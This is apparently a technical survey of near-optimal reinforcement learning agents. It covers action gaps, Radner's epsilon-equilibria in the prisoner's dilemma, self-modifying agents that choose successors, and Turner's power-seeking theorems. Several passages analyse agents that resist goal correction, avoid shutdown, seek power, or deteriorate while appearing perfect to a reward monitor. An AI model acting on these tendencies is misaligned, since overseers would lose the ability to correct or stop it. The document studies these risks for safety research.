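G also depends on which policies one allows. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that the action gap measures the loss from departing from the best action just once. It proposes a "policy gap" instead, the smallest difference in value at a state between a given policy and any policy that acts differently there. Suppose an agent chooses on every step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.99, with γ = 0.99. The action gap is 0.01, but a deterministic stationary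 policy that chooses wrongly does so on every step and loses 1. If ε is 0.5, an agent limited to deterministic stationary policies must always choose correctly, whereas an agent that can randomise or count its steps may sometimes choose wrongly (own calculations).

### Avoiding an action and knowing better

G can be much larger than the action gap in the state where the action occurs. Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light at a crowded intersection. A crash is then inevitable, and steering only slightly affects how bad it is.

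Suppose stopping at the light gives a total reward of 0.51, while running it gives 0.01 with good steering and 0 with bad steering. The action gap for steering is only 0.01, but a policy that runs the light and steers badly loses 0.51, so no 0.1-optimal policy does this. However, the claim that the car *would* steer well after running the light has a G of zero, because a policy that stops never reaches that situation, so how it would steer there doesn't affect its reward.

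Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs*, call this larger quantity the "deterministic return gap". It is the optimal value minus the best value of any policy that takes a given action in a given state, so it equals G for the claim that the agent never takes that action there. They note that it is never smaller than the value lost by taking the action once from that state.

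The same quantity limits how fast an agent can learn. Tirinzoni and colleagues study algorithms that find an ε-optimal policy with high probability in deterministic MDPs with noisy rewards. They prove that, with some exceptions when ε is very small, any such algorithm must try each action in each state on the order of 1/G² or 1/ε² times, whichever is smaller. The same rule held for the two slot machines in the previous section, with the gap between them in place of G.

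### Adding up the losses over many steps

The two facts about G concern a policy as a whole. Finding out how often a nearly optimal agent can make mistakes requires dividing its total shortfall among its actions.

Let the cost of an action be the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. The best action costs zero, and the second-best action costs the action gap. Write c₀ for the cost of the agent's first action, c₁ for the cost of its second, and so on. By the definition of cost, on average,

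Vmax(s₀) = c₀ + r₀ + γVmax(s₁)

The same equation holds for Vmax(s₁), Vmax(s₂) and every later state. Substituting each into the one before gives, on average,

Vmax(s₀) = (c₀ + r₀) + γ(c₁ + r₁) + γ²(c₂ + r₂) + …

The discounted rewards in this sum add up to V(π, s₀), the value of the agent's policy. Subtracting them leaves

Vmax(s₀) − V(π, s₀) = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

The shortfall therefore equals the expected discounted sum of the value the agent loses through its actions in the states it visits. This is a special case of the performance difference identity, which *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves for any two policies.

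Now suppose that every wrong action costs at least Δ. An ε-optimal agent has a total expected cost of at most ε, so

expected discounted number of wrong actions ≤ ε/Δ

where a wrong action at step t counts as γᵗ. With ε = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the discounted number is at most 2. The actual number can still be infinite, since discounting makes late mistakes cheap as seen from the start. If ε-optimality holds from every state, the limit of 2 applies afresh at each step. In a task of fixed length without discounting, the bound is simply on the expected number of wrong actions per attempt.

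Kakade and Langford's general version also shows why an agent that can't find any improvement may still be far from optimal, so the end of visible progress in training is not evidence of a small ε. If we measure how much better each action is than the agent's own policy, rather than how much worse it is than an optimal one, the identity averages over the states that an *optimal* policy visits, which the agent may rarely see. Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 states with a goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions move the agent left. An agent that starts at the left end and chooses at random needs on the order of 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, while always moving right takes about 50. Until the agent reaches the goal, its experience gives it no sign that any action is better than another.

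### The probability of a costly event

The same identity limits how often a nearly optimal agent can cause something bad. Suppose that whenever a certain event happens, the discounted costs of the agent's actions in that run add up to at least L. Costs are never negative, so if the event has probability P, the average cost over all runs is at least P × L. For an ε-optimal agent this average is at most ε, and therefore

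P ≤ ε/L

For example, if an event costs 50 and the agent is 1-optimal, the event has a probability of at most 2 per cent.

This is weak protection against catastrophes that have to be very rare. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no event can lower the return by more than 100. Even for an event that lowers it by the full 100, ε must be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a probability of at most one in a million. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, this takes about 100 million times as many samples as ε = 1 (own calculation). An agent may cause such an event less often than the bound permits, but we can't infer this from its near-optimality alone.

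The bound covers only harm that results from wrong actions. If a rover has a 2 per cent chance of getting stuck even on the best route, the bound does not cover that risk, because an optimal rover faces it too.

More importantly, L measures the loss according to the agent's reward function. Suppose a delivery robot receives rewards only for delivering parcels, and a vase blocks one of two equally fast routes. The robot loses no reward by breaking the vase, so L is zero and the bound does not rule out breaking it, however much the owner values it. If the route through the vase is faster, every optimal robot breaks it, and reducing ε makes the robot break it more reliably. A guarantee of near-optimality therefore prevents an outcome only if that outcome lowers the agent's reward.

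### Why gaps are often small

All of these bounds weaken as the gaps get smaller. Three common features of a task make gaps small: delay, rarity and similar options.

Discounting makes a gap in value smaller the later it occurs. Suppose the agent reaches the fork only after 20 steps without reward. Switching off still loses 0.45 at the fork, but measured from the start the loss is only 0.45 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.055. A policy that is 0.1-optimal from the start may therefore switch off every time.

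The action gap also shrinks as the reward gets further away. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 gets a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. Wasting one step reduces its discounted return by about 0.030 if the goal is ten steps away, but by only 0.004 if it is fifty steps away (own calculations).

Designers can widen such gaps by penalizing the agent for each step, but part of the increase is only a change of scale. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) reports an action gap of about 0.0024 for a task with a reward only at the goal, and 0.0485 when the agent instead receives a penalty of 1 for each step. Under either reward function, the best policy is the one with the highest expected discount factor on arrival at the goal. The step penalty multiplies every difference between policies by 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 here (own calculation) and matches the roughly 20-fold increase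 in the reported gap. A fixed ε becomes a stricter requirement, but the gap stays the same as a share of the range of values.

Rarity has the same effect as delay. If the agent reaches the fork in only one run out of a hundred, it loses 0.0045 on average by switching off there. *Gap-Dependent Unsupervised Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses rarity to construct tasks that are hard to learn. In these tasks, a wrong action in a certain state loses about ρ, but the agent reaches that state only with probability ε/ρ, so the average loss is about ε. The agent needs on the order of 1/ρ² visits to find the right action, and therefore on the order of 1/(ρε) attempts at the task. With ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, it reaches the state about once in a hundred attempts and needs about 10,000 attempts to get 100 visits (own calculation, ignoring constants).

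Similar options reduce G for claims about one particular option. Suppose the fork had a fifth option, another room with a reward of 0.849 per step. G for "enters room A" would fall from 0.45 to 0.009, because the new room is almost as good as room A. Such near-ties are normal when there are many options. If each option's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best two differ by 0.2 on average when there are four options and by 0.01 when there are 99 (own calculations). But G for "does not switch off" would still be 0.45, because entering the new room is also a way of staying on. A conclusion about a broad class of actions can therefore carry over in an environment where no conclusion about a single action does.

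Learning agents are also most likely to err where gaps are small. Many agents estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. If every estimate is within e of the true optimal value, the agent can only confuse actions whose values differ by at most 2e. By the identity above, its total shortfall is then at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the estimates can reduce the value by up to 2 (own calculation). *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes a trade-off in which a larger action gap makes mistakes less likely but increases the value each one loses.

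Some methods try to prevent these mistakes by changing the estimates. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) proposes learning rules that preserve the optimal policy but lower the estimated values of worse actions, so that errors are less likely to change the agent's choice. Performance improved significantly in its experiments. These rules don't change the rewards, so G stays the same and the benefit comes from a smaller ε. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Schaul and colleagues that ordinary training updates in deep reinforcement learning frequently change which actions look better, and that this helps the agent explore. Small gaps may therefore be useful during training, even though they make the agent's behavior harder to predict.

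### Radner and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

So far, the environment has stayed fixed while the agent's policy varied. When several agents interact, the best choice for each depends on what the others do, and a small tolerance for error can change the outcome completely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does.

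Suppose the same two players play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, there is no later play to influence, so both defect. In round 99, each knows that the other will defect in round 100 regardless, so neither can gain by cooperating, and both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, extends to the first round. In an equilibrium, where each player's strategy is an exact best reply to the other's, both defect in all 100 rounds and get 100 points each.

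The economist Roy Radner studied what happens when players settle for nearly the best replies. In an ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), Radner applied this idea to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every ε-equilibrium is close to ordinary competition. Radner applied the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma in 1986.

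Consider a player who cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The possible replies to this strategy include the following (own calculations):

| Reply | Total points | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in every round | 300 | 3.00 |
| Defect only in round 100 | 302 | 3.02 |
| Defect from round 50 onwards | 202 | 2.02 |
| Defect in every round | 104 | 1.04 |

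The best reply is to defect only in the last round, which gains 2 points, or 0.02 per round. If both players use the retaliating strategy, they cooperate throughout, and each scores within 0.02 points per round of a best reply. A tolerance of 0.02 per round therefore allows an outcome that is better for both players by 2 points per round.

Backward induction has this effect because it is a chain of small steps, each depending on the one before. Suppose both players plan to cooperate up to round k, unless the other defects first, and to defect from then on. Either could gain 2 points by defecting one round earlier, but if both do so, each gets 2 points less than under the original plan. Repeating this step a hundred times takes both players from 300 points to 100. A player who ignores gains of 2 points never takes the first step, and without it there is no reason to take the others.

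This can't happen against a fixed opponent. If the opponent always defects, a player loses 1 point each time it cooperates, so a player that scores within 2 points of the best reply can cooperate at most twice, as the bound ε/Δ implies. Two players with the same tolerance can cooperate a hundred times, because each one's cooperation makes cooperating nearly optimal for the other. An agent that can modify itself may face a similar problem if its later decisions play the role of the opponent's.

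Friedman and Oprea (2012) point out in *A Continuous Dilemma* that, by Radner's analysis, players don't even need to know each other's plans to come close to a best reply. Suppose one player will start defecting after some unknown round. If the other plans to cooperate until round 99, retaliating if necessary, they will never fall more than 3 points short of the best reply, or 0.03 per round (own calculation from their formula). A player who defects too early can lose far more. For example, starting in round 51 loses 96 points if the other player would have cooperated until round 99.

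### When to measure the tolerance

Radner's result depends on spreading a gain in the last round over the whole game. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) measures the gain at the moment of decision instead. In its version of the game, future payoffs are discounted, and defecting in the last round gains 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this gain is worth less than ε at the start if the game lasts at least 460 rounds (own calculation), so the players can cooperate throughout. But when the last round arrives, the gain is a full point. If players must be within ε of the best reply at every moment of decision, the only equilibrium for any ε below 1 is to defect in every round. ε-optimality from the start state differs from ε-optimality from every state in the same way.

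Mailath and colleagues mention an alternative that Radner also considered, averaging the gain over the remaining rounds. Under this rule, cooperation breaks down only towards the end. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a tolerance of 0.1, the players could cooperate for the first 81 of 100 rounds. A gain of 2 points in round 81 averages 0.1 per round over the last 20 rounds, and the same gain in any later round would average more than the tolerance (own calculation).

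They also prove that in any fixed finite game, a small enough ε leaves only the exact equilibria if players don't randomise and stay within ε of the best reply after every possible history. In the 100-round game, any tolerance below 0.01 per round is small enough (own calculation). This is consistent with Radner's result because he lets the game get longer as ε gets smaller, and a tolerance too small to permit cooperation in one game will permit it in a long enough one. In *Cooperation for pennies*, Conlon (1996) found that in a class of repeated games with smooth payoffs, a very small ε is enough to support full cooperation until very near the end.

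Experiments with people fit this pattern. Friedman and Oprea had pairs of students play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas and varied how often the players could change their choice. Once behaviour had settled, mutual cooperation was absent when players chose only once, took up about 30 per cent of the time when there were eight rounds, and approached 80 per cent when players could switch at any moment. In further sessions with two to 60 rounds, cooperation increased almost linearly as the rounds got shorter, as Friedman and Oprea had predicted from a model based on ε-equilibria.

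With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, a player who waited until the last round to defect risked at most about 5 cents per game with eight rounds, and less than 1 cent with 60 (own calculations from Radner's condition). The experiment didn't measure the players' tolerance directly, and theorists have also attributed cooperation in such games to altruism or to uncertainty about the other player. Friedman and Oprea cite an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which neither explanation accounted for how cooperation declined during the game.

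## Self-modifying agents: a reassuring theorem that needs exact optimality

In Radner's version of the prisoner's dilemma, players ignore a gain in the last round because it looks small from the start of the game. A single agent that can rewrite its own program can make the same kind of error, because it chooses now which policy it will follow later. It might make a change it would have good reason to regret, such as replacing a difficult goal with a trivial one.

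In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would avoid changing their own goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem about exactly optimal agents. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that the theorem does not extend to nearly optimal agents.

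### An agent that chooses its successor

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the policy that will make these two choices at the next step. It can leave itself unmodified by choosing its current policy again. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its successor then acts optimally for that function. The utility function plays the role of a reward function and assigns each step a number between 0 and 1.

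A modification matters only through the behaviour it leads to, because neither the utilities nor the agent's beliefs about its environment depend on the modifications themselves. Ordinary learning doesn't count as modification, because a learner that updates its estimates still follows one fixed rule that maps histories to actions.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it enter a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Whether it enters the command depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, so it enters the command. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will go on making the choices. It is therefore indifferent to modifying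 itself and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts what its successor would do. It does not enter the command, because it predicts that a successor with a constant utility would have no reason to win at chess.

The theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the *original* utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. Suppose a possible successor would choose a suboptimal action after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so choosing this successor lowers the agent's current value. An optimal agent avoids any such loss, however small, so it chooses a different successor. The same argument applies to that successor's choice of its own successor, and so on.

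Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues covers *every* optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily, so it rules out harmful changes, whereas Hibbard's result showed only that an agent could avoid them.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that an optimal agent might still rewrite its reward function into an equivalent one. This is safe only if the successor is also exactly optimal. Suppose an agent on its way to the fork swaps the rewards of "off" and room C in its reward function. An optimal successor still enters room A, so the change does no harm. But a successor that is 0.5-optimal for the new function may enter room C, which loses 6.75 under the original function (own calculation). Without the change, a 0.5-optimal agent could have lost at most 0.5.

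*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three substantial assumptions behind the theorem: the agent evaluates future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how a modification will affect its later policy, and the reward function does not itself reward modifications. The theorem also does not protect against a badly chosen utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its goal, and that it may modify itself to stop exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility.

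### Four departures from perfect rationality

Tětek and colleagues keep the model and weaken the agent in four ways. An ε-optimizer chooses an action whose value, including the effects of the successor it chooses, is at most ε below the best available. The other three kinds of agent optimise perfectly but have inaccurate knowledge. An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step. An ε-ignorant agent misjudges the probability of any event at the next step by up to ε. An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ below the correct one, γ*.

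For each kind, Tětek and colleagues give an upper bound on the value that the agent can lose from a later step onwards, measured from that step. The examples in the table use γ = 0.99 (own calculations). The largest possible value is 100 in the first three rows and 1,000 in the last, where γ* = 0.999. The half-life h, here 69, is the number of steps over which the agent's discount weights halve.

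| Departure | Limit on the loss after t steps | Size of error | Limit at the start | Limit after 459 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly optimal choices | ε/γᵗ, but at most 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Wrong utilities | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Too much discounting | about (2(γ*)ʰ − 1)/(1 − γ*) | 0.99 for 0.999 | 867 | 867 |

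The harm from the first limit grows exponentially with time. The harm from the other three stays constant because the theorem of Everitt and colleagues holds for any utilities and beliefs, including wrong ones. An agent that is exactly optimal by its own standards chooses successors that are exactly optimal by the same standards, so it passes on its errors without enlarging them.

A constant loss can still be large. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step until the first accident and nothing afterwards. One action is safe, and the other causes an accident 2 per cent of the time. An agent that estimates the risk of each action at 1 per cent is off by only one percentage point on each, but it has no reason to prefer the safe one. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about two thirds of the attainable value (own calculation, using a construction by Tětek and colleagues).

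The impatient agent can do even worse. If one option gives a reward of 1 on each of the first 69 steps and nothing afterwards, and another gives nothing for 69 steps and then 1 on every later step, the agent slightly prefers the first. Under the correct discount factor, the first is worth 67 and the second 933 (own calculation). Neither loss requires self-modification.

### A distant loss that draws nearer

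The proof of the exponential limit takes two lines. Let L be the average value that the agent loses from step t onwards, as seen from step t. From the start, this loss weighs only γᵗL. If the agent is ε-optimal at the start, γᵗL cannot exceed ε, and therefore

L ≤ ε/γᵗ

To show that an agent can come close to this limit, Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies, each of which hands over to the next. Suppose working earns 1 per step and idling earns 0, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The first 459 policies in the chain work and all later ones idle. The calculation is the same as the 459-step one at the beginning of the report, except that a series of successors replaces the single policy that counts its steps.

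The loss from the years of idling is 0.99 when measured from the start, which is within the tolerance. It is 2.7 when measured after 100 steps, 20 after 300 and 100 after 459 (own calculations). The agent makes no further mistakes in the meantime, so someone monitoring its rewards would see a perfect score until it stopped working. The loss doubles about every 69 steps because the agent accepted one distant loss at the start, and that loss counts for more as it gets closer.

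Idling forever from step t reduces G by 100 × 0.99ᵗ, so for any fixed ε, an ε-optimal agent may idle forever from some sufficiently late step. Heavier discounting makes that step earlier. With a tolerance of 1 per cent of the maximum value, the agent can forgo all reward after 44 steps when γ = 0.9, compared with 459 steps when γ = 0.99 (own calculation).

The limit also applies only on average over chance events. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, an agent may choose a successor that idles forever from the second step if a particular observation, which has a 1 per cent probability, occurs at the first step (own calculation).

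In slides for a 2021 workshop, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit". In a task of fixed length without discounting, a late loss counts in full when the policy is judged from the start, so the average loss from any step onwards is at most ε. Mailath and colleagues likewise show that judging a policy from the start is equivalent to judging it at each later moment if ε is zero or there is no discounting. In one of their examples, a single player can either continue the game or end it and lose 1. The player should never end it, but ending it late enough is ε-optimal from the start for any ε above zero. So the problem can arise without an opponent or self-modification.

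Whether the late loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care that much less about later rewards, they lose at most ε by their own standards. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it more likely that designers care about the long term and use discounting because long-term planning is too hard to compute. Only exponential discounting treats every moment alike and gives an agent consistent preferences over time. Under other forms of discounting, the agent expects its later self to abandon the plan that looks best now, so it has a reason to modify itself even if it optimises perfectly.

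### Requiring near-optimality at every step

The obvious remedy is to require that the agent's current policy be ε-optimal from every state, as measured by the original utility function. The chain of policies above fails this test after one step, when the loss from the later idling rises from 0.992 to 1.002 (own calculation).

The remedy also shows that self-modifying agents differ less from ordinary ones than they appear to. Everitt and colleagues prove that for every self-modifying policy there is an ordinary policy that takes the same actions in the world and has the same value. An ordinary policy with a memory can therefore also start idling after 459 steps if it only has to be ε-optimal at the start. Tětek and colleagues' theorem comparing the two kinds of agent assumes near-optimality only at the start for both, but its proof takes for granted that the ordinary agent remains nearly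 optimal at every later step.

The contrast does make sense for an agent that replans at every step. Such an agent may always plan to start idling 459 steps later, but it replans before then and keeps working. If it can replace its planner with a fixed program, it can commit itself to idling, because nothing will then revise the plan.

The requirement is hard even to state once successors differ from the original agent. It has to refer to the original utility function, because a chess agent that has changed its utility function to always return 1 is exactly optimal by the new function whatever it does. But the successor may have no motive to meet a standard based on a utility function it no longer has. It will also have made observations that the original agent hadn't, so the requirement has to specify whose beliefs determine the best available value at that point.

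To enforce the requirement, the first agent would have to compare each successor with the optimum in every situation the successor might reach, because ranking successors by their value today isn't enough. An exactly optimal agent doesn't need these comparisons, since any later loss with a positive probability already lowers the successor's value today.

A weaker rule would allow each modification to lose at most ε compared with keeping the current policy, measured at the time of the change. These losses can add up, so a hundred changes that each lose 1 could lose 100 in total (own calculation). The total is bounded only if the tolerances shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

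*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the probability of accepting a bad change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of passing a change that brings no improvement, and the tests were independent, the probability of passing at least one of a hundred such changes would be 99.4 per cent. Limiting the error probabilities of successive tests to 2.5 per cent, 1.25 per cent, 0.625 per cent and so on keeps the total below 5 per cent (own calculations).

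This guarantee covers improvement only on a specified evaluation objective, so an evaluation that ends after 400 steps would not detect idling that begins at step 460. Wu and colleagues also say their demonstration was too short to test whether the error rates hold over a long series of changes.

### How likely is the worst case?

Tětek and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that every nearly optimal agent will deteriorate this badly. They assume only that the agent's error never exceeds ε, and look for the most harmful behaviour this allows. They defend this approach by arguing that designers of powerful systems want formal guarantees, which have to cover the worst case.

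They also consider random errors in utilities and beliefs, and construct environments where the average loss is within a factor of 4 (for utilities) or 16 (for beliefs) of the worst-case limit. They have no such result for errors in optimisation. According to the workshop slides, these agents "deteriorate exponentially in time (in expectation)", but the expectation in the theorem is over chance events in the environment, not over the errors an agent might make. The theorem therefore gives no probability that an agent will choose a ruinous successor.

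The error may not require an unlucky or perverse agent. With γ = 0.99, a successor that stops working after 1,000 steps is worth only 0.004 less today than one that never stops (own calculation). A planner whose estimates are off by 0.01 can't reliably distinguish the two, so its choice depends on which successors it happens to consider and how it breaks near-ties.

An agent could reduce the risk by changing its policy only if the expected gain exceeds its own margin of error. Everitt and colleagues showed that exactly optimal agents don't need this rule. It could make a large difference for nearly optimal agents, but Tětek and colleagues doubt that knowing its own ε would necessarily help an agent, because its reasoning about ε would be subject to the same errors.

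The model is also pessimistic in assuming that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human can correct it afterwards. Tětek and colleagues suspect that limited powers of self-modification would lead to similar results over long periods, but they say this intuition needs checking. They think models with human correction, or with a full probability distribution over errors, might give more optimistic results.

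*On The Statistical Limits Of Self-improving Agents*, by Wang, Dorchen and Jin, identifies a different way a seemingly beneficial change can do harm later. An agent may improve its immediate or expected performance by increasing its capacity, meaning its ability to fit a wider range of patterns. But if its capacity can grow without limit, it may lose the ability to learn tasks it could have learned before. The paper shows that learning guarantees covering every possible source of data still hold after self-modification only if one fixed limit applies to the capacity of every model the agent could adopt.

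## Power-seeking: from optimal policies to retargetable ones

The theorem on self-modification fails once an agent is only nearly optimal. The best-known theorems on power-seeking also began as results about exactly optimal policies, but a later version replaces the assumption of optimality with one of retargetability.

Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed informally that intelligent agents with very different goals should all tend to seek resources and try to stay in operation, because both make almost any goal easier to achieve. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. With these theorems, Turner and colleagues set out to prove a version of it for MDPs.

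### POWER as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and treat each possible reward function as a goal. They keep the environment fixed, choose a probability distribution over reward functions, and average the optimal value of a state over that distribution. They then make two adjustments. They subtract the reward of the current state, because the agent can no longer influence it, and they multiply by (1 − γ)/γ to turn a discounted total into an average per step:

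POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (Vmax(s) − R(s))

where R(s) is the reward for being in state s. The capitals distinguish this quantity from power in the everyday sense.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or walk into a hallway with doors to rooms A, B and C. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After switching off, the agent receives the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so "off" has a POWER of 1/2. From the hallway, the agent can enter whichever room has the highest reward. The highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the hallway has a POWER of 3/4 (own calculations).

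One action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads to states with more POWER. Walking into the hallway therefore seeks POWER compared with switching off. But at the original fork, where the agent enters a room directly and can never leave, a room has the same POWER as "off". So an agent can avoid shutdown without seeking POWER in this sense.

POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. For example, if the agent is certain to be rewarded only for being off, the "off" state has the most POWER. The definition of POWER also doesn't imply that optimal policies seek it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. This is possible because POWER averages the value attainable under each reward function, whereas the probability that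 an action is optimal depends only on how often it is best.

### Swapping the rewards

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by considering every way of reassigning a single function's rewards to the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever function one starts from, at least as many of these reassignments support the claim as contradict it. At the original fork, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0.85, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10 to the four options. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of them, and a room does in the other 18.

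The proof pairs each reward assignment that makes "off" strictly best with one that makes room A strictly best, by swapping the rewards of "off" and room A. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour a room as favour "off".

In larger environments, the swap must exchange whole sets of possible futures. The larger branch must contain a copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller one, with the states relabelled. Turner and colleagues prove that when this holds, along with some conditions on how the branches connect, the larger branch tends both to be optimal and to have more POWER, for every discount factor.

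They acknowledge that few environments have such exact symmetries. Differences in delay are enough to break them. Suppose the agent can switch off in one step but needs 20 steps to reach any of the three rooms, with no reward on the way. With γ = 0.9, the extra delay multiplies the value of each room by 0.135. If the four rewards are random, switching off is optimal about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent when all options are equally close (own calculation).

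This problem disappears at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward per step over infinite time. Only the states where it ends up matter, however long it takes to get there. Turner and colleagues prove as a corollary that, for any given state, such an agent will not stay there forever under most reward functions if it could stay in another state instead. For example, a robot tends not to idle forever at the exact centre of a room, but it may cross the centre on its way elsewhere.

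Shutdown is different because designers usually model it as a terminal state, which the agent can't leave. The agent can reach other end states only by avoiding shutdown, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids it. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man next to a ghost. Moving towards the ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while moving away leaves thousands of possible end points. Most reward functions therefore favour moving away, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

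Turner and colleagues write that "our results only apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs", though they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. An action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1, but they have no matching result about which actions are optimal for γ just below 1.

### The fork with random rewards

For the original fork, we can calculate how much of the conclusion holds for nearly optimal agents. Let the four rewards be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and let c be ε expressed as a difference in reward per step. Since a reward of r per step is worth 9r at the fork, ε = 9c. All figures in this subsection are our own calculations.

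Suppose "off" has reward x. Every ε-optimal deterministic policy avoids "off" if the best room has a reward above x + c. The probability that none of the three rooms does is (x + c)³, or 1 if x + c is greater than 1. Averaged over x, this is (1 − c⁴)/4 + c. Therefore

probability that every ε-optimal policy avoids "off" = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4

Conversely, every ε-optimal deterministic policy chooses "off" if all three rooms have rewards below x − c. This has a probability of (x − c)³ when x is greater than c and is impossible otherwise, so on average

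probability that every ε-optimal policy chooses "off" = (1 − c)⁴/4

For all other rewards, some ε-optimal policies switch off and others don't.

| c | ε | Every policy avoids "off" | Every policy chooses "off" | Both allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Once c passes a value just above 0.25, fewer than half of rewards make every ε-optimal policy stay on. Adding rooms raises this share. With 99 rooms and c = 0.1, the probability that every ε-optimal policy avoids "off" is 0.89, compared with 0.99 for exactly optimal policies. The reduction is again about c, because the agent may switch off whenever the reward for "off" is within c of the best room's.

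When both choices are allowed, the outcome depends on the kind of error the agent makes. With c = 0.25, an agent that stays on whenever this is allowed does so for 92 per cent of reward functions. The figure falls to 50 per cent for an agent that switches off whenever that is allowed. An agent that treats all four options alike, for instance by choosing at random among those within c of the best, stays on 75 per cent of the time whatever the value of c, because it is equally likely to choose each option. So a large shortfall leaves the tendency to stay on intact if the agent's errors don't favour any particular option.

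### An agent that can't find two rare actions

Errors do favour particular options when an agent has discovered only some of them. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. At the start, half of the actions take the agent left and half take it right. On the left, half lead to terminal state 1 and half to terminal state 2. On the right, one action leads to state 3, another leads to state 4, and all the rest lead to state 5.

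An optimal agent has more POWER on the right, where it can choose among three terminal states, than on the left, where it can choose between two. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. But an agent that learns by trying random actions will almost certainly never find two of the three states on the right. For this agent, going right leads only to state 5, which has an average reward of 1/2, so it is better able to achieve its goals from the left.

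Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy in the definition of POWER with the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function. In their lottery analogy, some policy buys the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person therefore has the power to win.

Limited knowledge also reverses the agent's tendency to go right. If both agents maximise average reward, the optimal one goes right for three fifths of random reward functions and the limited one for only a third. On average, the limited agent earns 0.083 less reward per step than the optimal one, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a moderate loss is enough to reverse the tendency (own calculations).

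### Retargetability in place of optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) finds that the pairing argument doesn't need optimality. The argument uses optimality only to ensure that swapping the rewards changes the choice, and many other decision procedures have this property.

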